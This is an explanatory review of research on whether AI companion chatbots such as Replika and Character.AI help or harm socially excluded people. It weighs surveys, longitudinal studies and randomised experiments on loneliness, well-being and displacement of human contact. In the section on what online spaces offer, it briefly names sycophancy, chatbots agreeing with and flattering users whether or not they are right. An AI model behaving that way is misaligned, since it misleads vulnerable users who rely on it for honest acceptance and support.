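# Risks and benefits of AI companions for socially excluded people

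## Social exclusion, AI companions and three predictions

AI companions are chatbots and talking devices that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies built some of them for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Some users have plenty of other company, while others turn to a companion because the people around them shun them, cannot reach them or do not understand them. A companion might give this second group support that they cannot get elsewhere, or it might make it easier for them to go on living without other people.

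### Exclusion, isolation and loneliness

Social exclusion occurs when stigma, disability, poverty, distance or other people's rejection keeps someone out of ordinary social life. In *The Multi-dimensional Analysis of Social Exclusion*, a report for a British government task force, Levitas and colleagues (2007) define it more broadly, to include the denial of resources, rights and services as well as "the inability to participate in the normal relationships and activities" open to most people. A chatbot can't make a building accessible or pay for transport, so the part about relationships matters most here.

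Exclusion is easy to confuse with loneliness and social isolation. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes loneliness as the painful feeling caused by a gap between the relationships people want and those they have. Social isolation is an objective lack of contact, which researchers can measure by how many people someone sees or how many hours they spend with others.

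A wheelchair user who cannot get into most of the cafés and clubs in town is socially excluded, but may be neither isolated nor lonely if they live with a partner and see two close friends every week. People can also be lonely without being excluded. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) describes an interview with a recently divorced AI companion user who dealt with more than a hundred people a day at work but still missed having a deep conversation with anyone.

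Social isolation and loneliness often occur separately. Pavlidis (2025), in *Gendered associations of situational and dispositional factors with exclusion from social relations*, analysed answers from 36,814 older people in Israel and 18 European countries. The survey asked them to name the people with whom they discussed important things, and anyone else who mattered to them. Only 2.5% named nobody. Of those, 53.8% counted as not lonely because they answered "hardly ever or never" to all three questions about loneliness. More than a third of the whole sample named at least one person and still reported some loneliness. Feeling excluded is also distinct from loneliness, though the two often occur together. *The association of falls with loneliness and social exclusion*, which draws on the German Ageing Survey, reports a correlation of .51 between them, where 1 would mean that they always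 rise and fall together.

The distinction affects how to interpret nearly all the evidence on companions, because most studies measure loneliness or general well-being. Making an excluded person less lonely is worthwhile, but the person may be just as excluded as before.

### What makes a chatbot a companion

People attributed understanding to chatbots long before the current ones. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early therapist program. ELIZA gave users a compelling illusion of empathy, even though they knew it only matched patterns in what they typed.

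Current products add a lot to that. A companion usually has a persona, meaning a name, a character and often a face or a voice. On Character.AI, users can write the personality themselves. A companion may also remember earlier conversations and bring them up again, and it is available at any hour. Eom and Renner interviewed 20 users, recruited from Reddit forums about AI companionship, and found that they saw these technical features as the qualities of a partner. One user's chatbot had stored conversations involving someone who had since died. The user found it comforting when the chatbot mentioned that person, because someone else seemed to remember them too. Another user had coffee with the companion each morning and checked in again at lunch and in the evening.

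None of this requires a product sold as a companion. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, includes any conversational system that people use repeatedly as a friend, confidant, partner or coach, however its maker markets it. It puts therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured treatment, in a separate category. That seems right, since we can learn little about open-ended companionship from the better evidence for those chatbots, which concerns short-term relief of symptoms. General assistants belong with companions when people use them this way. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees set up a chatbot character for help with a new job in healthcare, talked to it every day, moved on to other subjects and eventually began to call it a friend.

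This drift makes companion use hard to count. In a February 2026 survey of US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The companionship figure may well be too low, because people who treat a chatbot as company don't always describe their use that way. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, and 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it. When the same people described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

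### Three predictions

Research on earlier technologies offers three predictions about who should gain from AI companions and who should lose. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, uses the HomeNet studies of early internet users to compare the first two, which compete with each other.

Social compensation is the prediction that people with the least offline support gain the most. They can find conversation and information online that they lack locally, while well-supported people have less to gain and might replace strong relationships with weaker ones.

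In the opposite pattern, rich-get-richer, people who already have good relationships gain the most, while those without them gain little or end up worse off. Sociable people know how to get support from others, both online and offline, and they already have friends to write to.

Displacement is the prediction that time and trust given to a technology replace human contact. Some authors call it substitution.

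All three predictions need some adjustment for chatbots. The internet connected people to each other, so a shy person could fail online for the same reasons as offline. A chatbot requires no social skill and doesn't reject anyone, which strengthens the case for compensation, but it doesn't add anyone to the user's social circle. If well-connected people still gain more, it must be for a different reason than before. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) suggests one: students with good support may use a chatbot's replies to sort out their feelings and prepare to ask someone for help. Students without that support can prepare just as well, but they have nobody to ask.

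The argument that AI companions displace human contact also looks stronger than the same argument did for email. Messaging a friend gives both people contact. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that time with a companion involves no other person, so the user's friends and family may lose company as well.

### How data could tell them apart

Suppose a survey measures each person's well-being, how much they use a companion, and their network, meaning the number of people they are close to. A researcher can then fit this equation:

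well-being = a + b(use) + c(network) + d(use × network)

Here *a* is the well-being of someone who doesn't use a companion and has no network, *b* is the difference that each unit of use makes to someone with no network, and *c* is the difference that each close person makes to someone who doesn't use a companion. The last term lets the effect of use depend on the network, so one extra unit of use changes predicted well-being by *b* + *d*(network).

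Social compensation predicts a negative *d*, so the benefit shrinks as the network grows. With invented values of b = 0.4 and d = −0.1, an extra daily hour goes with a gain of 0.4 points for a person with no close friends, no change for a person with four, and a loss of 0.4 points for a person with eight. The rich-get-richer pattern predicts a positive *d*. With b = −0.2 and d = 0.1, also invented, an extra hour goes with a loss of 0.2 points for the person with no close friends and a gain of 0.6 for the person with eight.

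When the outcome is something bad, such as loneliness, the signs reverse, so a negative interaction term points to the rich-get-richer pattern rather than compensation. Hu surveyed 1,200 Chinese vocational students three times, about eight weeks apart, and measured their loneliness and how supported they felt by chatbots, rather than how much they used them. The interaction between chatbot support and human support was −0.132, meaning that feeling supported by a chatbot went with a larger later drop in loneliness among students who had more human support. Students with little human support showed no clear drop, but they did not become lonelier either, so this is at least the milder form of the rich-get-richer pattern.

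Even with well-being as the outcome, a negative *d* does not establish compensation. Use could harm everybody and merely harm isolated people less, so b + d(network) must also be above zero for people with small networks. The equation is also symmetrical, so the same *d* describes how the value of a network changes with use. In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues found an interaction of −0.11 between network size and the intensity of chatbot use of all kinds. By their coefficients, heavier use went with higher well-being, and more so for people with small networks (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size, against 0.14 at one above), which is the pattern expected under compensation. The same interaction also fits their own interpretation, which is that a large network went with less extra well-being among heavy users, and they take this as a sign of substitution.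 When they replaced intensity with a yes-or-no measure of whether companionship was the person's main purpose, the interaction was close to zero. Companionship users reported lower well-being than other users, by about the same margin whatever the size of their network.

Testing for displacement requires different data, because the equation takes a person's network as given, while the displacement claim is that companion use changes it. If a single survey shows that heavy users see fewer people, they may have stopped seeing people because of the companion, or they may have turned to it because they already saw few people. To separate these explanations, a study has to measure human contact, then companion use, then contact again, and check whether heavier users lose more contact than lighter users who began with the same amount.

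Few studies do this. Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users after about a year and found that those more engaged with chatbots at that point spent less time with other people in person. But they measured in-person time only in the second survey, so the study cannot show that anyone's contact fell. The 63% dropout rate may also have biased the results, although Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for it.

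Studying excluded people also raises a problem that better measurement won't fully solve. A companion can't reduce human contact for someone who has none, but it could displace contact that the person would otherwise have sought and found. Nobody can directly observe that missed contact in a single life.

### Four things an online space can offer

Well-being scores do not reveal what a person got from a technology, and excluded people have used online spaces for rather different things. Four of them matter most:

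1. Information, such as how to apply for a benefit, what a diagnosis means, or whether a feeling is normal.
2. Acceptance, meaning a place to speak openly without ridicule or punishment.
3. Peers who also need something from you. A member of a support group gives advice as well as taking it, and others notice when that member is away.
4. A route to offline contact: a meeting, a local group, a friend of a friend.

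A chatbot can clearly supply the first, though with some errors. It can also supply a version of the second, which users value. An autistic person interviewed by Eom and Renner said that people judged them for oversharing and that telling an AI felt safer. It is less clear whether such acceptance is worth as much from a system prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users whether or not they are right.

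A companion differs most from a forum on the third. A chatbot may say that it missed the user, but it has no problems that the user's advice could solve, and Hu notes that it cannot take on the shared activities and long-term obligations of a friend or relative. The fourth is less clear. A companion cannot introduce the user to anyone, but it might help them prepare to meet people. One of Eom and Renner's interviewees had built a simulator for practising social situations, and another said that talking to an AI had made them want company in general again. Both were volunteers from enthusiasts' forums, so their reports show that this can happen, but not how often.

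The sections on LGBTQ people, autistic and disabled people, older people living alone, and members of incel and eating-disorder forums compare each group with this list.

### Compared with what?

Kiesler and colleagues observed that the internet's effect on people may depend partly on what they give up to be online. The same holds for AI companions, and what people give up varies widely, even among Eom and Renner's few interviewees. One described waking at night, unsure whether they were having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, with no friend or therapist to call at that hour. For another, the alternative was an hour of therapy every other week. A third talked to an AI on the sofa in the evening while their husband was upstairs programming.

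Even if a chatbot behaves identically, its effect depends on what company or support the user would otherwise have. If they would have no one, a mediocre conversation may be a gain. If they have access only to a limited or slow service, the chatbot may help between appointments, or it may become their reason for skipping the next one. If someone nearby is willing to spend time with them, there is a serious possibility that the chatbot will displace that contact. Socially excluded people are presumably in the first two situations more often than most users are, so average results may not apply to them. In the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, 59% of the original sample were in a romantic relationship.

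A survey of users, however large, cannot show how they would have fared without an AI companion, because it includes no non-users and people choose whether to use one. If lonely or unhappy people are more likely to seek out a chatbot and use it heavily, heavy users will look worse off even when the chatbot is helping them. Selection can also make companions look more helpful than they are, because people who found them useless or upsetting have often stopped using them before the survey, and those who respond to a call on a fan forum are mostly people who kept using them.

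A randomised experiment deals with the selection problem by randomly assigning people to an AI companion or a comparison condition, so later differences between the groups come from the assignment. The researcher still has to choose the comparison. If the comparison group writes in a diary, the experiment shows whether a chatbot is better than a diary. Someone whose real alternative is a weekly call from a volunteer learns little from that result.

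## Does going online help people with few friends? From the HomeNet studies to Character.AI

In the 1990s, Robert Kraut, a social scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues followed Pittsburgh families through their first years online in a project called HomeNet. About 25 years later, Kraut co-wrote the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. HomeNet's first results suggested that the internet made people lonelier, but that finding had mostly disappeared within three years, so early results about AI companions deserve some caution.

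### HomeNet's first families

In 1995 and 1996 the HomeNet team gave computers and internet access to 93 families recruited through high school journalism programmes and community organisations. Software recorded how long each person spent online, how much email they exchanged and how many websites they visited. The team surveyed participants about their social lives and mood before the study began and again in May 1997.

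Kraut, Patterson and colleagues (1998), in *Internet Paradox*, studied 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households. Heavier internet users began talking less with their families, and their local and distant social circles shrank. They also became lonelier, more stressed and more depressed, though all these effects were small. The team called the results a paradox because people had used the internet mostly to communicate, which usually improves well-being.

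The analysis controlled for how lonely or depressed each person was at the start, so it doesn't simply show that lonely people spent more time online. But Kiesler and colleagues later pointed out that these families had stronger social ties than the population as a whole, and that few of their friends and relatives were online yet. The internet could disrupt their existing relationships without giving them much access to people they knew. Kiesler and colleagues thought a more socially deprived sample might have done better.

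In February 1998 the team surveyed the families again and analysed the 208 people who had completed at least two of the three surveys. Over the two to three years, only the rise in stress remained. Greater internet use was linked to increases in depressive symptoms in the first 12 to 18 months and to decreases after that. It was also linked to increases in loneliness at first, but not later.

Kraut said in Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001) that the internet had become a better place since 1995. The number of Americans with internet access at home had more than quadrupled in three years, so the families could reach many more of the people they cared about. The families had also become more experienced users, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

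An internet connection becomes more useful to a lonely person when their sister or an old colleague gets one too. An AI companion doesn't improve in that way, because it doesn't connect the user to other people. If companions do harm people at first, the harm might still fade as users learn how to handle them or as the products improve, but the most obvious reason for the recovery in HomeNet wouldn't apply.

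### Extraverts gained more

The second HomeNet study began in 1998 with 446 people in 216 Pittsburgh households that had recently bought a computer or a television. Kiesler and colleagues had planned an experiment in which they offered free internet service to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the other half $225. Within six months, 84% of the group given money had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of the group offered free service, so the comparison was useless. The team instead pooled all the participants and compared their changes over a year with how much they said they used the internet.

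On average, heavier internet users did well. Their local and distant social circles grew more (coefficients of 0.12 and 0.15), they spent more time face to face with family and friends (0.09), and their positive mood rose (0.14). Their stress also rose slightly. As the sample gained internet access, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television, so the internet apparently displaced television rather than time with other people.

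Extraverts and introverts differed in a way the averages did not show. The interaction between internet use and extraversion was −0.08 for loneliness, −0.12 for negative mood and 0.09 for self-esteem, all in the extraverts' favour. Suppose that all the scales are in standard deviations (about one person in six is more than one standard deviation below average) and that internet use makes no difference to loneliness at average extraversion. Then one extra unit of internet use goes with 0.08 less loneliness for someone one unit above average in extraversion, and 0.08 more for someone one unit below. The difference is small but fits the rich-get-richer pattern, and Kiesler and colleagues interpreted it that way.

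They also concluded, on much weaker evidence, that people with less social support had worse outcomes. Only two interactions with social support were significant: as they used the internet more, better-supported people had a larger rise in family communication (0.05) and in computer skill (0.10), neither of which is a measure of well-being. Introversion is a temperament, and an introvert can have three close friends and want no more, while an extravert may be housebound or shunned. HomeNet mostly shows that the internet did less for people who were less outgoing, though it is often cited as showing that the internet failed people with few friends.

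People with weak social support were slightly more likely than others to use the internet to meet new people or visit chat rooms (the correlation between support and such use was −0.11). But when Kiesler and colleagues added people's reasons for going online to their models, the overall results hardly changed, so the study can't show whether the chat rooms helped them.

### Who seeks companionship on Character.AI

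Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published their Character.AI survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. All participants had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. The researchers measured participants' social networks by asking how many relatives and how many friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. The well-being score averaged answers to six questions on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

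People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to say that companionship was their main purpose. The difference was about three percentage points per standard deviation (coefficient −0.03), and 11.8% of the whole sample gave that answer. Network size had no clear link with how intensively people used chatbots in general. People with fewer confidants were somewhat more willing to tell chatbots personal things.

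The link between small networks and companionship also depends on how companionship is measured. Zhang and colleagues also looked for it in the words people used to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot, and in chats that 237 of them donated. With the descriptions, the coefficient was again −0.03, but the margin of error just included zero. In the chats, the link disappeared. Single people were about five percentage points less likely to name companionship as their main purpose. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named it. On this evidence, having few friends is a poor predictor of using a chatbot for companionship.

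Non-binary people are the group in the survey most likely to face exclusion because of who they are. They made up 5.1% of the sample, nearly 60 people. They used chatbots less intensively than women, the comparison group, but were about 18 percentage points more likely to say they used them mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of social compensation, in which marginalised people look to chatbots for connection they lack offline.

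That plausibly explains why non-binary users came, but it doesn't show that they benefited. Their well-being was about 0.5 lower than women's in the models that took network size into account, and the survey did not test whether companionship went with better or worse well-being for non-binary users. Their greater interest in companionship also did not appear in the relationship descriptions or the donated chats. Perhaps they were more willing to choose companionship as an answer, or perhaps 60 people are too few to tell.

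### Lower well-being among people who want company

People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored 0.48 lower on well-being than others who used it equally intensively. The gap was 0.32 when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use from relationship descriptions. In the donated chats, well-being was 0.27 lower for each step up in the share of companionship. The association is fairly convincing because it appears in three rather different measures.

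The size of this gap is less certain. For people whose main purpose was companionship, it fell to 0.22 in a model that controlled for network size and left out intensity. Half of the questions in the well-being score also concern loneliness, support and belonging, so someone who goes to a chatbot because they feel alone will have a low score before using it.

Even if companionship had no effect on anyone, a slight tendency for unhappier people to seek it could produce the whole gap. About 12% of users are in the companionship group. If the 0.48 is in standard deviations, as the published table labels it, each standard deviation of lower well-being would need to make a person only about five percentage points more likely to seek companionship. (The calculation multiplies 0.48 by 0.118 × 0.882, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when 11.8% of people say yes, and ignores the other controls.)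 A person one standard deviation below average would then have a 17% chance of using the chatbot mainly for company, compared with 12% for an average person. That seems entirely believable. It doesn't prove that companionship is harmless, but the gap alone is weak evidence of harm.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap was wider among intensive users, mainly because well-being rose with use among people who used chatbots for purposes other than companionship. For them, each step up in intensity went with 0.30 higher well-being. For companionship users, the interaction subtracts 0.31, which leaves a slope of −0.01, so their well-being was about the same whether they used chatbots a lot or a little.

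The results for disclosure look worse. Among people who used chatbots for purposes other than companionship, those more willing to confide in one had slightly higher well-being (a slope of 0.08). Among companionship users, the slope was 0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30, so those more willing to confide had clearly lower well-being. In human relationships, confiding usually goes with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may reveal a great deal to a chatbot without getting the mutual confiding that makes disclosure valuable between friends.

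But the donated chats suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people in serious trouble have more to disclose and would score low on well-being with or without a chatbot. Of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% concerned emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". The interaction was also clear only for people who named companionship as their main purpose. When Zhang and colleagues used the relationship descriptions instead, the interaction was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

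### What the network interaction supports

The result most directly relevant to people with few friends is the interaction between network size and the intensity of all chatbot use. The table shows the well-being predicted for four kinds of user from the coefficients for intensity (0.25), network size (0.51) and their product (−0.11). "Few" and "light" mean one standard deviation below average, "many" and "heavy" mean one above, and zero is the prediction for an otherwise similar user who is average on both.

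| | Light chatbot use | Heavy chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Few close people | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Many close people | +0.37 | +0.65 |

"Few" here means roughly one relative and one friend to confide in.

Zhang and colleagues focus on how much better off people with many confidants are than people with few. The difference is 1.24 among light users but only 0.80 among heavy users, which they interpret as displacement.

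The rows seem to fit social compensation better. Among people with few confidants, predicted well-being is 0.72 higher for heavy users than for light users. Among people with many confidants, the difference is 0.28. Well-connected heavy users have the highest predicted well-being of the four groups, whereas one would expect them to be worse off than well-connected light users if chatbots were making friendships less valuable. By these coefficients, heavier use would go with lower well-being only for someone more than 2.3 standard deviations above the average network size, which is a score of about 10 out of 12, or at least five relatives and five friends to confide in.

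The numbers fit compensation better than displacement, but only weakly support it. People with many friends already have high well-being and may have less room to report more, which would produce the same interaction even if chatbots compensated for nothing. The intensity scale is also an odd mix of daily time and questions about how many chatbots people can talk to about private matters, whether they are proud to tell others that they use them, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Someone who is proud of a hobby and says so may well be happier than someone who hides it. In the models based on donated chats, intensity had no positive link with well-being (−0.08, with a margin of error that included zero).

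Above all, the interaction concerns chatbot use of every kind, including games and storytelling. When Zhang and colleagues tested companionship as the main purpose, its interaction with network size was 0.07 and could easily have been zero. Companionship users were an estimated 0.29 below other users among people with few confidants and 0.15 below them among people with many, but the data can't distinguish the two gaps. If chatbot companionship compensated for a lack of friends, the gap should have been smaller or reversed among people with few confidants, but the results show no sign of this.

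Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that any such interaction is too small to matter. They ran an equivalence test to check whether the effect lay within limits set in advance, here 0.10 in either direction. Yet the published 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.14 to 0.28, beyond those limits, so the test presumably used a different scale. Only about 130 people named companionship as their main purpose, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference between those with few friends and those with many.

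Descriptions of this result have also changed. In their preprint's abstract, Zhang and colleagues wrote that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who "lack strong human social support". The 2026 version drops this claim and reports no evidence for it. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), makes a similar claim, stating that intense chatbot use among people with smaller networks "was correlated with a poor sense of well-being", most strongly when companionship was their main motive.

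The published tables don't support this. Among people with few friends, the group the summary warns about, heavy users have higher well-being than light users, though lower than people with many friends, as the table above shows. None of the published models combines network size, intensity and companionship, which the second half of the sentence would require. The headline's claim that companions may worsen loneliness is a reasonable worry, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show that anything got worse.

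### Following people over time

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, for advice on life decisions, regular conversation or companionship.

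Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. On this measure, isolation and chatbot use seemed to influence each other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. The second was a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater chatbot use did not predict a later fall in connection.

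Both measures therefore support the idea that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only one suggests that chatbots make them lonelier. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that emotional isolation varies from month to month, while a sense of social connection is more like a stable self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to change quickly. She may be right, but it could also be that the single question picks up passing low moods and the broader measure is more trustworthy. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

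Measuring chatbot use before loneliness rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but a slow decline could still produce the same sequence. Someone who becomes gradually more depressed over a year might feel isolated in January, start talking to a chatbot in May, and feel even more isolated by September, as they would have without the chatbot. Folk and Dunn accounted for life events such as breakups and moves, which helps with sudden shocks but less with a decline that has no obvious trigger. Neither of their measures counts how often people saw anyone, so the study can't show that chatbots displaced human contact, even if the effect on loneliness is real.

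Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which someone who is starving should eat if they have nothing else.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in what Replika users wrote on Reddit. The researchers identified people who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected everything they had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They then matched 1,984 of these people with users who had posted in similar ways beforehand. One comparison group posted in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, another in forums about voice assistants, and a third in forums about films and cute animals. This is a quasi-experiment, which imitates random assignment by comparing people who looked alike before one group changed its behaviour.

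Software trained on Reddit's mental health forums then classified each post. By one method of comparison, expressions of loneliness were 63% to 106% higher among Replika users, depending on the comparison group, and expressions of suicidal thinking were 28% to 52% higher. These relative differences are alarming, but such posts are presumably rare. Yuan and colleagues also compared how each group changed from the first year to the second. Expressions of loneliness rose about half a percentage point more among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and expressions of suicidal thinking rose 0.6 to 1.4 points more.

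The study counts a person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start of companionship, but they may have used the app for months before that. Joining a forum also gives people a new place to talk about being lonely, so their posts may have changed because they were discussing a different topic. In February 2023, near the start of the sampling period, Replika suddenly restricted romantic and sexual conversations, which upset many users and sent some of them to Reddit.

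Yuan and colleagues matched people on their average mood over the previous year, which can't account for a crisis just before someone starts using a companion. A bereavement in the last fortnight would barely alter that average, but it might well lead someone to Replika, and it would fill their later posts with loneliness and grief. Expressions of grief did change among Replika users compared with most of the other groups. One of the 18 companion users whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed had lost his girlfriend, and had set up a celebrity character on Character.AI as a new girlfriend because it was positive in the way that she had been. In a case like his, the loss explains both the sadness and the decision to use a companion.

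The Reddit data do not consistently support displacement. Replika users' ratio of replies to new posts fell compared with that of people in the voice assistant forums, but there was no clear change compared with people in the film and animal forums. The data cover only conversation on Reddit.

### Would companions widen social inequality?

If AI companions worked as the internet did for introverts and extraverts in the HomeNet studies, they would deepen social inequality by adding to the advantage of people who already have plenty of human support. This could happen either because people with little support get less out of a companion than others do, or because companions are equally harmful to everyone but people with little support use them more often.

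The evidence on the first possibility is mixed. Hu's findings among Chinese students fit it, since feeling supported by a chatbot went with a larger fall in loneliness among those who also had human support. The Character.AI survey suggests the opposite for chatbot use in general, because the difference between people with few and many confidants was smaller among heavy users. For companionship, the survey finds no clear difference.

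For the second possibility, the survey allows a rough calculation under the worst-case assumption that companionship use caused the whole gap in well-being between companionship users and others. About 15% of people one standard deviation below the average network size used Character.AI mainly for companionship, against 9% of people one standard deviation above it. At a loss of 0.22 each, those extra six percentage points would lower the average well-being of the poorly connected group by about 0.013. With the larger figure of 0.48, the loss would be about 0.03. The difference in well-being between the two groups is close to 1, so companionship use would account for at most 3% of it.

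The calculation covers only people who already use Character.AI, and its result would change if using chatbots for companionship became much more common among people with few friends than among others. The loss of 0.22 is also an average. It would be modest if spread evenly, but it could equally reflect no effect on most companionship users and serious harm to a few, perhaps including some of those who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot.

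## Experiments that assigned people to talk to a chatbot

Surveys cannot easily show whether using a chatbot makes people lonely or lonely people are more likely to use one. Since 2023, several research teams have therefore randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot or, in one case, to give it up. Their results seem to conflict. Talking to a chatbot for fifteen minutes made people less lonely in one experiment, two or three weeks of use made no clear difference in two others, and a month of personal conversations made French adults lonelier.

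### Fifteen minutes of conversation

The most favourable result comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 the researchers recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online jobs, and had them spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, some talked to the same chatbot after being told it was a person, some messaged another participant, some watched YouTube, and some sat alone without a device. Everyone answered questions about their loneliness before and after.

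Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to another participant. The effect sizes (the change divided by the spread of scores) were 0.25 and 0.24, both small by the usual standards.

The human in this comparison was a paid stranger in a chat window, so the result doesn't mean that a chatbot is as good as a friend. Sitting alone was even easier to beat, because it made people lonelier (from 41.2 to 46.1). YouTube is a more useful comparison because it is an ordinary distraction. Loneliness fell by 3.1 points among the 37 people who watched it, which just missed statistical significance, so the chatbot's advantage over YouTube was under four points.

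About half of the recruits failed a comprehension check, and after these and other exclusions, 227 people remained across the five groups. Most of those who failed got one confusing question wrong, and the results held when De Freitas and colleagues included them.

The chatbot's manner also influenced its effect on loneliness. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend?* describes a further experiment in which a deliberately useless bot had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a warm and helpful one had the largest. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this mainly to feeling heard, the sense that someone has understood you and taken you seriously.

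In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people talked to an AI companion every day for a week. Loneliness fell after the conversations, but the journal version (2026) describes these as "momentary reductions", which would be consistent with loneliness returning by the next morning.

### Two or three weeks

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychology researcher at the University of British Columbia (UBC), led an experiment on whether the relief lasts. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the team assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group chatted with Sam, a chatbot the team designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Another texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

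Afterwards, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely. Those who had talked to the chatbot, Sam, did no better than those who had kept a journal, although they reported less negative mood after a chat than the journal group did after writing.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. But students were more likely to respond with care when talking to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that they never get the chance to give it to a chatbot.

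Another, more ordinary explanation is that the human pairs met in person at the start of the study, as Lila Metko mentions in a summary for the newsletter BrainPost. Students in that group so gained an acquaintance at a university where they knew few people, and they were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study ended. The difference might have been smaller if the human partners had stayed anonymous. The study's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, describes the result as initial evidence.

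*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, there was no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or in social health, a score based on questions about belonging and satisfaction with one's social life.

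That result rules out large effects but not small ones. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/78 + 1/77), using the usual 5% significance threshold), and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. For the UBC experiment, which had about 99 students per group, the same calculation gives about 0.4.

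Guingrich and Graziano found that the Replika group wanted company more than the group that played word games. On day 7, the Replika group scored 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting support, company or someone to talk to, against 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14 and had disappeared by day 21. Talking to a chatbot may have made people want company more, which is useful if they have people to turn to. It may equally have reminded them of the company they lacked.

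People who began with a stronger wish for connection tended to see more human qualities in Replika, and those who saw more human qualities were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. But seeing more human qualities was not linked to their social health scores, so the benefit may have been mostly perceived. Few people seem to have formed a habit of using Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarizes the study, reports that four weeks after the experiment, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

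### A month of personal conversations

In the largest experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with the other half, who carried on as usual, people who had the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and they ate more dinners alone.

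In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that there were 12,365 participants and that the conversation group spent less time with friends and family in person. They still rated their conversations as pleasant, more so than the control group did.

The abstract reports the direction of these effects but not their size. Fréget and colleagues calculated in the plan they published beforehand, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, that 8,000 completed surveys would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment this large can establish an effect so small that hardly any participant would notice it. Such an effect may still matter because so many people use chatbots, but "AI makes people lonelier" could describe a very small average change.

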